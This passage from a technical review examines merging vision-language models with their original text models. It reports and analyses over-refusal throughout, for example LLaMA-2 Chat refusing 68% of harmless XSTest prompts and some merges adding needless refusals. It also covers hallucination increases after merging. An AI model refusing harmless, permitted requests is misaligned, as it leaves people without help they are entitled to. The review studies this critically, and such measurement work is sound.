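Ratzlaff and colleagues had guessed that the largest weight changes damaged the model's language ability. Yu and Ananiadou instead guess that the largest changes hold the new visual skill and that many small changes together cause the forgetting. Their method, Neuron-Fusion, adds up the absolute weight changes in each neuron (a single row or column of a weight matrix) and marks the neurons with the highest totals. It then removes most of the individual changes throughout the model, for example with TIES, and restores the changes in the marked neurons.

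The method can restore a neuron in two ways. Suppose visual training changed the neuron's four weights by 0.06, −0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, which gives a score of 0.10, and the removal step kept only the first change. The "replace" version puts all four changes back. The "rescale" version multiplies the surviving change by 0.10/0.06, which raises it to 0.10 and restores the neuron's old score. The method then adds the resulting changes to the original model's weights.

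The table gives average accuracy over seven language tests and six visual ones. The last row shows the Neuron-Fusion variant with the best overall score, which starts from plain task arithmetic and uses replacement.

| Method | Llama 3, language | Llama 3, visual | Mistral, language | Mistral, visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM, unmerged | 57.1% | 64.8% | 55.4% | 63.1% |
| Original weights (λ = 1) | 62.9% | 48.6% | 56.9% | 32.5% |
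| Task arithmetic | 61.4% | 63.9% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| TIES | 62.4% | 62.2% | 57.6% | 62.6% |
| DARE | 56.9% | 64.9% | 55.7% | 63.1% |
| Neuron-Fusion | 61.9% | 63.9% | 57.8% | 62.7% |

DARE barely changed either model. This is expected because it preserves each change on average, so it doesn't by itself pull the model toward the original. The other methods recovered most or all of the lost language skill and lowered visual benchmark scores by at most 2.6 points.

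When language and vision count equally, Neuron-Fusion's best variant beats plain task arithmetic by about a quarter of a point on each model. The scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 questions per test, so a difference this small could easily be chance. Three of the five Neuron-Fusion variants did worse overall than task arithmetic on each model. These results show only that the best variant does about as well as task arithmetic, not that Neuron-Fusion consistently beats the other methods, as Yu and Ananiadou conclude.

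The loss on one test was also larger than the visual average suggests. Neuron-Fusion lowered Llama 3's GQA score from 66.0% to 58.2%, but a gain of 3.4 points on ScienceQA partly offset this in the average. Task arithmetic and TIES show the same pattern. A developer whose model answers questions about everyday photographs would therefore lose more accuracy from these merges than the average implies.

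The evidence somewhat favors Yu and Ananiadou's view of which changes matter for vision. TIES keeps only the largest changes, and here it preserved nearly all of the visual score. When Yu and Ananiadou restored a growing fraction of the most-changed neurons, visual accuracy rose steeply until the fraction reached 30%, while language accuracy slowly fell. But they didn't compare this with restoring randomly chosen neurons, and restoring any of the visual training could raise the visual score.

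### Merging only the late layers

Wang and colleagues chose by depth instead. To find out which layers of a VLM use the image, they processed the image tokens normally before layer k and removed them from the attention keys and values from layer k onward. After that, the only image information available to the text tokens is what they absorbed in earlier layers. Repeating the test for every k shows how much each additional layer of access to the image helps.

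In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, cutting off the image from layer 8 left an MMBench score of 27.2%. Cutting it off from layer 13 left 63.5%, almost the full 64.0%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers and went from 35.5% at layer 9 to 80.3% at layer 16, with 83.1% when nothing was removed. Wang and colleagues divide the curves for their five VLMs into three stages:

- In the early layers, the model processes image and text largely separately, and access to the image helps little.
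- In the middle layers, it connects the two, and accuracy rises quickly.
- In the late layers, accuracy levels off.

Where the plateau begins depends on the test. On GQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still lost almost ten points when the image disappeared from layer 18 onward.

Wang and colleagues argue that the late layers have already incorporated the image information and that their main problem is weakened language ability, so original weights should help most there. The plateau shows only that these layers no longer need direct access to the image tokens. All nine benchmarks involve images, so the study does not measure language ability directly.

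Their method, PlaM (plateau-guided model merging), changes only the four attention matrices in each layer (query, key, value and output), from a chosen start layer to the last. The remaining weights keep the VLM's values. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with layer 22 as the start, the merge touches about 11% of the backbone. The formula has two free coefficients,

merged = λ₁ · original + λ₂ · VLM

which needn't add up to 1. The table compares merges at different depths on the English and Chinese versions of MMBench.

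| Layers merged | LLaVA-1.5-7B, English | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Chinese | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, English | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 55.6% | 77.2% | 73.5% |
| Early | 62.8% | 45.7% | 78.0% | 73.3% |
| Middle | 60.4% | 47.4% | 77.6% | 74.0% |
| All | 56.1% | 41.2% | 78.4% | 73.3% |
| Late (PlaM) | 65.0% | 55.9% | 79.0% | 74.9% |

Merging at full depth lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by 7.9 points in English and 14.4 in Chinese, while the late merge raised both scores slightly. The full merge changed little on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It also changed little on the other three Qwen models, where no percentage score moved by more than 1.2 points.

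The comparison heavily favored the late merge, because Wang and colleagues searched for its best λ₁, λ₂ and start layer separately for every model and test. Their grid includes λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 1, which is the unmerged VLM, so the best setting could never score below it. Many of the reported gains are under two points, and picking the best of so many settings could produce gains of that size by chance. Wang and colleagues evidently didn't do the same search for the early, middle and full merges, because a full merge tuned this way couldn't have lost 14 points.

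The chosen settings also vary too much to describe a single repaired model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the best start layer ranges from 16 to 29 depending on the test, and λ₁ from 0.1 to 0.6. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture, the coefficients are 0.1 and 1.3. If the two models' weights are similar, these coefficients enlarge the attention matrices by about 40% and nearly double the scores that determine where the model attends. Any gain on POPE may therefore come from sharper attention and have little to do with the original model's skills. Wang and colleagues don't report results for one fixed setting on all nine benchmarks.

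The pattern within LLaVA-1.5-7B is still useful. Merging early or middle layers lowered scores considerably, as one would expect if those layers connect the image to the text. Merging the late layers may lower scores too. On the English test, the drops from the early and middle merges total 4.9 points, while the full merge caused a drop of 7.9. If all three merges used the same coefficients and their effects added up, the late layers would account for the other 3 points.

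It is also unclear which model Wang and colleagues merged with LLaVA-1.5-7B. They list its base as LLaMA-7B, but its original chat model is Vicuna 1.5. If they used a plain Llama model, the merge would also have undone part of Vicuna's chat training, which could have made the drop in benchmark scores larger and would not have helped restore refusal.

A full merge may have had little effect on the Qwen models only because the chat model's share was small. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, tried seven merge settings to recover the ability to follow exact written instructions. None restored it in Qwen2.5-VL, and only the two mildest avoided a substantial further loss. Stronger mixes can therefore harm these models even on text, so they probably affect vision too.

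A late merge would be an attractive repair if it restored refusal. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether it does, and the answer depends on which layers refusal relies on.

### A released model with a large text share

Cohere used a much larger merge share in two released VLMs. *Aya Vision* (Dash, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes the models, which have 8 and 32 billion parameters and work in 23 languages. After visual training, the developers merged each model with the text model it started from. According to *Tiny Aya Vision*, a later Cohere Labs community project, they tried a range of weights and gave the multimodal model a weight of 0.4 at both sizes, which is a merge share of λ = 0.6.

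At that share, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral would have failed most questions on GQA. Merging raised Aya Vision 8B's win rate on image tasks against Pangea-7B, another multilingual VLM, from 58.1% to 70.0%. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's reply. On text, the merged model's win rate was only 5.92% below that of its original text model, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's was 22.1% below that of its own text model.

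The difference from Mistral may come partly from how the results were measured. A judge who compares full replies rewards clear, fluent writing, which the original text model is good at, whereas GQA accepts only the expected short answer. Some of the 11.9 points could therefore reflect better writing about the same visual information. The training data may also matter. Dash and colleagues had a larger model rewrite the answers in their image data, which raised the average length from 14 words to 100, so their VLM had less of a tendency to give short answers for the merge to disrupt. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and win rates don't measure refusal.

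*Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization* (2025) has since used the same merge, together with extra text-only training data, to keep a VLM's multilingual skills. Cohere Labs' community project plans to apply the merge to a model with 3.35 billion parameters and is testing merge weights from 0.3 to 0.7. Its developers expect that a smaller model may tolerate merging less well because it has fewer redundant parameters.

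Merging has also worked, to a limited extent, on much smaller models. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* describes two six-layer models trained from the same random starting weights on at most 100 million words, an amount meant to resemble what a child hears. One was trained on text alone and the other on text and captioned images. Merging them with a weight of 0.3 on the text-only model helped the multimodal model keep its grammar scores late in training.

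The merged model's accuracy held roughly steady on Winoground, a test of matching a picture to one of two captions that use the same words. But comparable models score only 52% to 56% on that test, where guessing gives 50%, so accuracy had little room to fall. These models had no safety training, so there was no refusal to restore.

### Errors that accuracy tests can miss

A merged VLM can keep its scores on visual questions and still describe things that aren't in the picture. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) found this in *MergeHEIR* when they merged four versions of one VLM, trained separately for charts, geometry, reading text in images and general visual questions. They used eight merge methods and measured hallucination with AMBER, which reports the share of image descriptions that mention something absent from the image.

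For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, merging raised the average hallucination rate from 33.5% for the four specialists to 54.4% for the merged models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate rose from 20.8% to 25.4%. Every merged model hallucinated more than its specialists did on average. Ordinary accuracy did not reflect this problem. The eight merged 3B models all scored between 60.6% and 61.1% on seven visual tests, while their hallucination rates ranged from 41.0% to 59.6%.

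All four specialists shared one frozen vision encoder and differed only in their language weights, so merging did not change the encoder's output for a given picture. The extra errors arose in the language weights, which a merge for refusal also changes. Li, Fang and colleagues think that each specialist's layers had adapted to one another in how they use visual information, and that averaging disrupts this. They brought the 3B models' rates down to between 20% and 25% with further training on 10,000 pairs of better and worse replies, but a developer who needs that step can no longer avoid training.

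None of the four partners was an original chat model, so a merge that restores refusal may not produce an increase of the same size. The closest evidence on such a merge is Wang and colleagues' POPE results, in which merging LLaVA-1.5-7B at full depth lowered its score from 87.0% to 85.3% and the Qwen models' scores changed by 0.2 points or less. But POPE tests only yes-or-no answers about named objects, so a model can score well and still invent details in a longer description.

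## Does a merged model still answer harmless requests?

A merge that makes a VLM refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse safe ones. Only one merged VLM seems to have a figure for this over-refusal, which rose by about six percentage points. That model combines two VLMs and does not include an original chat model.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so the ASR can't show whether a model still answers harmless requests. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on attacks against language models and found that 66 reported an ASR, but only three measured whether the model was still useful. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), Qwen2-VL refused 90.85% of the unsafe prompts, more than any other model tested, and it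 also did worst on the safe ones.

### What the XSTest figures show

XSTest is a common test of over-refusal in text. Its safe prompts contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. The test pairs them with unsafe prompts (*CourtGuard*, 2026). The over-refusal rate is the share of the 250 safe prompts that a model refuses. Lee and colleagues ran XSTest on most of their models.

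| Model | Built on LLaMA-2 Chat 7B | Built on Vicuna 1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 68.0% | 27.3% |
| VLM | 19.6% | 25.3% |
| VLGuard mixed into visual training | 21.2% | 27.8% |
| VLGuard afterwards (safe partner) | 73.2% | 92.8% |
| Merged model | not reported | 31.1% |

The merged Vicuna model refused 31.1% of the safe prompts, compared with 92.8% for its safe partner and 24.7% for its visual partner. If over-refusal averaged the way the weights do, and the safe partner's share was 0.4 as in the LLaMA-2 merge, the merged model would have refused about 52%. Its ASR stayed at about 1% on text and images, so the merge kept nearly all of the safe partner's refusals of harmful requests while removing most of its refusals of safe ones. Preference training on SPA-VL gave a much worse result with the same VLM, with an over-refusal rate of 57.0% and an ASR of 33.9% on text.

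A single run on 250 prompts would give percentages that are multiples of 0.4. Most of the Vicuna percentages are not, so Lee and colleagues may have used a different number of prompts or averaged several runs. XSTest contains no images, so it doesn't test whether a merged model needlessly refuses questions about pictures. The merged Vicuna model scored 12.5 points below its visual partner on the visual benchmarks, and such refusals could account for some of that gap.

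### An over-cautious original

The table also shows a risk of interpolating toward the original chat model. LLaMA-2 Chat refused more than two thirds of the safe prompts, and visual training reduced this to less than a fifth. A merge that undoes part of the training can undo this improvement too.

At a merge share of λ = 1, the model handles plain text exactly as LLaMA-2 Chat does, so it again refuses 68.0% of the safe prompts. Nobody has published results for the values in between. If over-refusal changed linearly with λ, an equal average (λ = 0.5) would refuse 43.8%. The attack success rate could follow a differently shaped curve, so some value of λ might restore much of the refusal of harmful requests with less over-refusal.

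With Vicuna, over-refusal is only two points higher than in the VLM even at λ = 1. A developer can therefore learn a lot about how merging will affect over-refusal by running XSTest on the original chat model first.

### Merging a refuser with a classifier

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, measured both kinds of refusal after a merge. Their study was small and text-only, and used a single one-billion-parameter model, Gemma-3-1B-IT. They fine-tuned one copy on about 9,000 medical prompts from CARES to classify prompts into four levels of harmfulness, and another on 262,000 WildJailbreak examples to refuse harmful requests. They then merged the two copies in equal shares using four methods. One of these, DARE-TIES, drops entries at random before resolving sign conflicts.

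| Model | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts not refused | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 28.7% | 92.9% | 0.3% |
| Classifier | 0.8% | 100.0% | 77.0% |
| Refuser | 88.0% | 73.8% | 0.8% |
| Plain average | 81.1% | 81.0% | 12.7% |
| SLERP | 81.2% | 80.5% | 12.9% |
| TIES | 82.2% | 74.3% | 0.6% |
| DARE-TIES | 85.3% | 72.9% | 0.8% |

All four merged models kept most of the refuser's resistance to jailbreaks, but they also refused more harmless prompts than the original Gemma. The plain average refused somewhat fewer harmless prompts than the refuser. DARE-TIES refused four percentage points more jailbreaks than the plain average, but also eight points more harmless prompts. The refusal rates on harmless prompts are consistent with a test of 210 prompts, so the half-point gap between the plain average and SLERP would be a single reply.

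The two task vectors hardly conflict in direction, since they are almost at right angles (cosine similarity 0.011). But the refuser's changes are four to five times as large as the classifier's in every layer. TIES favours large changes, and it kept the refuser's sign in 73.5% of the sign conflicts. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the difference in size lets refusal overwrite the ability to recognise degrees of harm.

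The accuracy figures don't quite support this. Guessing among four levels would score about 25% if the levels were equally common, so a score below 1% suggests that the replies contained no usable label. The merged models may still be able to recognise harm but no longer answer with a label. An equal merge also halves the classifier's small changes, which might be enough to stop it from giving labels even without interference from the refuser. Merging the classifier with the unmodified Gemma would have tested this, but Choudhary and colleagues didn't try it.

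Retraining the refuser on only 9,000 examples made its changes smaller, but classification still failed in three of the four merges, with an accuracy of at most 10.5%. The DARE-TIES merge reached 20.0%, but it refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks and left 92.4% of harmless prompts unrefused, almost the same as the original Gemma. It had removed refusals of jailbreaks along with refusals of harmless prompts.

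### How the scoring changes the numbers

Over-refusal rates depend on the judge, as ASRs do. Wan and colleagues applied eight scoring methods to the same replies from two Llama chat models under attack. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 of the replies by hand, 48 of them as harmful. The table compares four of the methods with those labels.

| Method | Harmful replies missed (of 48) | Other replies counted as harmful |
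|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

Keyword matching counts even an obvious joke as harmful if it contains no refusal phrase. OpenAI Moderation checked only the reply and flagged many refusals, some because they mentioned bombs. A language-model judge with written criteria and a yes-or-no verdict matched the human labels best. When a judge scored replies from 1 to 5 instead, the ASR was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful and 1.3% if only 5 did.

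Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to judge whether answers were harmful. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), it also marked too many replies as harmful. It agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies, and all five errors were safe replies marked as harmful. A lenient judge is therefore unlikely to explain the very low ASRs of Lee and colleagues' merged models. However, both checks used text conversations. When the harmful request is in an image, a text-only judge receives only the reply and a neutral prompt.

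Keyword matching is also unreliable for counting refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared three methods with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. Keyword matching agreed with the human labels on 77.5% of the replies, compared with 94% for GPT-4o and 90% for the judge model from SORRY-Bench. It missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones. A missed refusal makes a model look more dangerous on harmful requests and more helpful on harmless ones.

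*PL-Guard* (2026) warns that matching phrases can also cause the opposite error, counting caveats and hedged answers as refusals. LLaMA-2 Chat often calls itself "just an AI", which could have inflated its 68.0% refusal rate on XSTest. Lee and colleagues say in their main text that they scored XSTest with keywords, but in their appendix they say they used GPT-4. The scoring method matters because merging can change a model's stock phrases as well as whether it refuses.

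Language-model judges also need suitable categories. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), some replies directed people to support services without complying with a harmful request, but a classifier counted them as engaging with it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a judge that separates direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal. The paper combines XSTest with OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts on sensitive topics. Newer models may need harder tests, since *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found the older over-refusal tests close to saturated for six models.

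### Did the safety vectors cause blanket refusal?

Adding a safety vector gave the two medical VLMs near-perfect scores on most safety tests, but Zhao and colleagues report no separate test of whether the models refuse harmless requests. Their judge for medical requests couldn't have detected such refusals, because its printed instructions describe each request as "a user instruction that the model should not comply with", so a refusal always passes.

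Both models still answered many medical exam questions correctly, so neither refuses everything. But some of the drop in accuracy from RESTA could be due to refusals, because a refused question gets no credit.

Exam questions rarely sound dangerous, so a model can answer them and still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences for text models kept refusals below 1% on average across tests of science, mathematics and coding. The same defences raised the refusal rate by 8.3 and 16.1 points on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

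CARES is the one safety test in Zhao and colleagues' study that includes harmless prompts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CARES*, sort replies into acceptance, caution and refusal, and award points according to how harmful the prompt is:

| Harm level of the prompt | Accept | Caution | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Severe | 0 | 0 | 1 |

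The prompt set started with equal numbers of prompts at each level, before duplicate removal and filtering. If the proportions stayed about equal, a model that refused everything would score about 0.75. The best of the 26 models tested scored only 0.71, so the overall score is a poor way to detect blanket refusal.

RESTA scored 0.744 on CARES for Lingshu and 0.785 for HuatuoGPT-Vision, and the searched combinations scored 0.735 and 0.783. These scores are suspiciously close to 0.75, but a score of 0.744 could come either from a model that refuses almost everything or from one that answers every harmless prompt and refuses about two thirds of the harmful ones.

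Zhao and colleagues also don't say whether they used this scoring table. If they used one minus the ASR, as on their other safety tests, a model that refused every prompt would score 1, and the missing points would mean the models still gave some harmful answers. Separate results for the harmless prompts would settle the question, and they could compute these from the replies they already have.

### Labels on image tests

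Over-refusal of images needs a separate test that includes both safe and unsafe combinations of picture and request. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) audited six benchmarks that label such combinations and found that a model can sometimes match the labels without understanding the scene.

In the chat part of MSSBench, the unsafe pictures tend to be larger because they came from a different source. Labeling a picture unsafe whenever its longer side exceeds 640 pixels is correct 82.3% of the time, which matched or beat six of seven commercial models. The two open models that ranked the scenes best apparently didn't rely on this cue, since padding every picture to the same size barely changed their rankings.

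Other benchmarks have different problems. In HoliSafe, the best text-only score separated safe from unsafe cases with an AUROC of 0.914, meaning that it ranked a random unsafe case above a random safe one about 91% of the time. MOSSBench has 300 harmless items and 244 unsafe ones, but they form two separate groups, so a model could tell them apart by style. All the SIUO items in the audit are unsafe, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly.

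Recognising a risk also doesn't guarantee a suitable reply. Barrios and Barrios tested two small VLMs on 150 pairs of scenes from MSSBench, using the same request for both scenes in a pair. The unsafe scene received the higher internal risk score in at least 92% of the pairs. But when the models answered freely, Qwen3.5-2B warned of a risk in 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones, and LFM2.5-VL-3B did so in about a quarter of each. The judges disagreed about Qwen's answers about unsafe scenes, with GPT-6.1 Sol finding warnings in 65% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 in 45%.

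Pairs like these would be suitable for testing a merged VLM. In one pair, someone asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, first from above a rail yard and then while standing on the track. A model that has become cautious about certain words would respond to both the same way. Barrios and Barrios have released 88 pairs on which the size rule does no better than chance, though some weaker cues remain in the image files.

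## Which layers hold refusal, and is it enough to merge those?

Several experiments suggest that the middle layers matter most for refusal, but restoring a few of them brings back only a small part of it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same layers also take in most of the information from the image, so restoring them could reduce the VLM's visual accuracy more than restoring layers that vision hardly uses.

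### How researchers located the "safety layers"

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the depth at which aligned text models begin to distinguish harmful questions from ordinary ones. They recorded each layer's hidden state, the vector it passes to the next layer, at the last token of each question. They compared these vectors for pairs of questions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the middle layers, a clear gap opened between the similarity of two ordinary questions and the similarity of an ordinary question and a harmful one. Comparisons with pretrained versions of the models suggested that this gap comes from alignment training.

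To find the exact boundaries, they scaled up the weights in a range of layers and counted how many harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model refused. They kept widening the range as long as this increased the number of refusals. Baek's slides on the paper list the resulting ranges, numbering layers from 0: layers 6 to 14 for LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, 6 to 12 for Llama 3 8B, 6 to 11 for Gemma 2B and 11 to 15 for Phi-3-mini.

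Baek notes that the study covered few models and used a small private dataset of 721 items. The layer boundaries are also based on over-refusal, so some of these layers may make a model refuse prompts containing certain words without helping it recognise harm.

### Why similarity doesn't show the cause

Lee and colleagues tested whether visual training damages these layers. Every 400 training steps, they gave harmful text questions to LLaMA-2 Chat 7B and to the VLM they were building from it, and compared the models' hidden states. The similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. It fell gradually during training.

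These numbers don't show which layers caused the loss of refusal. Each layer works on the output of the one before it, so if training had changed only layer 3, the hidden states would differ from there to the end, even with the later weights unchanged. The last layers also prepare the next word. A model about to apologise must have a different hidden state there from one about to comply, so low similarity in those layers may be a result of lost refusal.

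In another of their comparisons, training the VLM on VLGuard restored its refusals and changed its hidden states mainly in the higher layers, where similarity to the VLM before this training fell to nearly 0.7. Training it on more image conversations instead left the similarity fairly constant across layers. The two kinds of training therefore affect the model differently, but this comparison also doesn't show which layers a merge would have to change.

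### Freezing layers during visual training

Freezing layers gives better evidence because researchers can measure how keeping those layers' weights fixed affects refusal. Li, Yao and colleagues proposed freezing the safety layers while fine-tuning text models. Lee and colleagues froze these layers during visual instruction tuning of LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, which has 32 layers, and also tried freezing the layers on either side.

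| Frozen layers | Visual average | Text ASR | Image ASR | Over-refusal (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 58.6% | 97.3% | 25.1% |
| 0–5 | 65.1% | 65.3% | 98.4% | 21.3% |
| 6–14 | 65.2% | 41.3% | 91.5% | 27.4% |
| 15–31 | 48.3% | 61.6% | 97.9% | 26.1% |

Freezing layers made the model safer only when the frozen layers were 6 to 14. The number of frozen layers can't explain this, since freezing the last 17 didn't lower the ASR and reduced visual accuracy by 16 points. Freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered text ASR by 17.3 points, but it was still about four times the original chat model's 10.4%, and image ASR fell by only 5.8 points. Most of the safety loss therefore occurred even though layers 6 to 14 kept their original weights. Lee and colleagues suggest that the gain on images was small because the original model's safety knowledge is mostly about text.

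The true gain may be smaller, because the three safety figures in the table's first row may be a copying error. In Lee and colleagues' main results, the same VLM without frozen layers had an ASR of 54.4% on text and 96.2% on images. The figures in the table are almost identical to those of the VLM built on Vicuna 1.5. With the main results as the baseline, freezing lowered text ASR by 13.1 points, reversing about 30% of the safety loss. When they repeated the experiment with Vicuna, freezing lowered text ASR from 58.7% to 47.6%, reversing about a quarter of the loss, and image ASR from 97.3% to 93.7%. Visual accuracy fell by about one point.

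The visual scores show that a model can learn to use images without changing layers 6 to 14, but restoring those layers after training could still hurt performance. When they are frozen from the start, the other layers learn to work with the original weights. In a finished VLM, the other layers have adapted to the changed weights, which a merge then alters.

### Copying refusal into models that lack it

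In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weight matrices from an aligned text model into an unaligned model with the same architecture. This is equivalent to a merge in which the aligned model's share is 1 in those matrices and 0 everywhere else.

The experiments used two pairs of models. The first pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of it with safety training on about 15,000 examples. Both have 28 layers. The second pair, with 32 layers each, is Llama 3.1 8B and saferlhf_ultra_sft, a safety-tuned model that started from Llama's Instruct variant. If the Llama 3.1 8B used here is the plain pretrained model, the two also differ in general instruction tuning, and the copied weights carry the effects of that tuning as well as refusal.

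The harmful requests came from AdvBench and from two sets that pair harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, TwinPrompt and SGXSTest. The researchers kept up to 30 requests per set that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered. They later repeated the main experiments on the RealSafe pair with 100 new harmful prompts that met the same condition. They also used 100 harmless prompts that RealSafe refused and its partner answered. The table shows how many of each the combined models refused.

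| Weights copied from RealSafe-R1-7B | Harmful prompts refused (of 100) | Harmless prompts refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| Feed-forward, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| Both types, first half of the network | 24 | 4 |
| Both types, second half | 44 | 7 |
| Both types, middle five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Feed-forward, layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |

Attention weights control how a model moves information between tokens, while feed-forward weights process each token separately. Across both pairs and all three sets of harmful requests, copying the feed-forward weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. Size may partly explain the difference, since the feed-forward matrices contain about seven times as many weights as the attention matrices in the Qwen architecture and about four times as many in Llama 3.1. The ratio of 61 to 8 refusals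 is close to Qwen's seven-to-one ratio of weights. Whatever the reason, restoring only the attention weights brings back little refusal.

The feed-forward weights also brought back needless refusals, so merging only those weights could do the same. However, the 33 needless refusals are not an ordinary over-refusal rate, because RealSafe refused all of these harmless prompts.

### How many layers a merge would need

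Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari next divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers and ran a greedy search. They began with the unaligned model, copied in whichever block restored the most refusals, and repeated this until they had copied every block. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six combinations of model pair and test set.

This result is weaker than it sounds. On SGXSTest, the block had no lead in refusals in either pair, so a tie-break based on other safe answers decided the choice. In the Llama pair, it restored only 2, 0 and 1 of 30 refusals on the three sets. On the 100 new prompts, it restored 13 refusals, compared with 11 for the next-best block, layers 20 to 23. The half of the network that restored more refusals also differed between the pairs. In the RealSafe pair, it was the second half. In the Llama pair, the first half restored 18, 2 and 10 of 30 refusals,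 compared with 0, 2 and 0 for the second.

On the 100 prompts, the greedy search gave these totals:

| Feed-forward blocks copied | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 13 | 29 | 42 | 52 | 54 | 64 | 61 |

A block's effect depends on which other blocks are already in place. The second block in the search, layers 16 to 19, restored at most seven refusals by itself but raised the total by 16 when added to layers 8 to 11. Adding the last block, layers 0 to 3, lowered the total by three. The models sampled their replies with some randomness, so a difference of three could be due to chance, but five of the six earlier searches also included a step that reduced refusals. Within layers 8 to 11 of RealSafe, copying layers 8 and 9 together restored fewer refusals than copying layer 8 alone on all three test sets.

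Merging only the best block would therefore restore about an eighth of these refusals. A VLM may need less merging, because it still refuses some requests and its weights have moved away from the original model's in a different way. Even so, testing layers one at a time could miss combinations that work well.

Other researchers choose the layers separately for each fine-tuned model. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera and colleagues (2025) merge selected layers of Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2 7B Instruct after fine-tuning on mathematics or medical questions. They report fewer harmful outputs than the alternatives they tested, without a significant loss of task performance. Safe Pruning LoRA (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) removes a text model's adapter from layers where it weakens safety. This restores the original weights in those layers, which is the same as interpolating with λ = 1 there and λ = 0 elsewhere.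 Both methods suggest that selective merging can work in text models, but a VLM also has to keep its visual skill.

### The merge that is kindest to vision changes other weights

PlaM, the method of Wang and colleagues, merges only the attention weights of late layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it starts at layer 16 at the earliest, which is layer 15 in the refusal studies because they count from 0. This is just after the last of LLaMA-2 Chat's safety layers.

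A merge tuned for visual scores may therefore restore little of the model's refusal behavior. This is an inference from separate experiments, mostly on text models, and no published study appears to have tested it.

Merging the middle layers instead would probably reduce performance on image tasks more. In the same numbering, LLaVA-1.5-7B gained most from access to the image in layers 7 to 11, which are within the range that Lee and colleagues froze. Over those layers, its score on POPE, a yes-or-no test about objects in images, rose from 51.6%, little better than guessing, to 82.1%. Merging the middle layers lowered its score on RealWorldQA, a test of questions about everyday scenes, from 56.1% to 51.0%.

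The conflict may be milder in other VLMs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B took in most of the image information later, in about layers 12 to 21 of 36, and merging the middle layers changed none of the four Qwen models' percentage scores by more than 0.9 points. If refusal in these models depends on earlier layers, a developer might be able to restore it with little loss in performance.

Late layers could also matter more for refusal than the weight experiments suggest. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, gave VLMs a safety instruction that made them decline questions they could otherwise answer correctly from the image. The instruction consistently shifted the late hidden states toward refusal, although architectures differed in how they organised refusal internally. Suppressing the activations related to refusal made the models answer again.

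*Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that steering activations in selected early vision layers of Qwen3-VL-4B could increase or reduce refusal. Scaling activations in selected later layers made the model reject 96% of unsafe inputs, but also more safe ones. Both interventions changed activations, not weights. Activations in a late layer can reflect a decision that earlier weights produced, so these results don't show that restoring late weights would restore refusal.

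### A comparison that would settle it

A direct test could use LLaVA-1.5-7B and its original chat model, Vicuna 1.5. An experimenter could merge one of two nine-layer groups, either layers 6 to 14 or layers 23 to 31. In each group, the merge could cover the attention weights, the feed-forward weights or both, with shares of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, giving 24 merged models. Merging random sets of nine layers would show whether the position of the layers matters or only their number, and using one of PlaM's published settings would show how a merge tuned for vision affects refusal.

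After testing refusal, over-refusal and visual accuracy, the experimenter should compare merges that lose the same amount of visual accuracy, because mixing in the same share of the chat model's weights can cause very different losses at different depths. The inference about PlaM would hold if the late attention merges left text ASR near LLaVA-1.5-7B's 58.7% while the middle feed-forward merges lowered it substantially.

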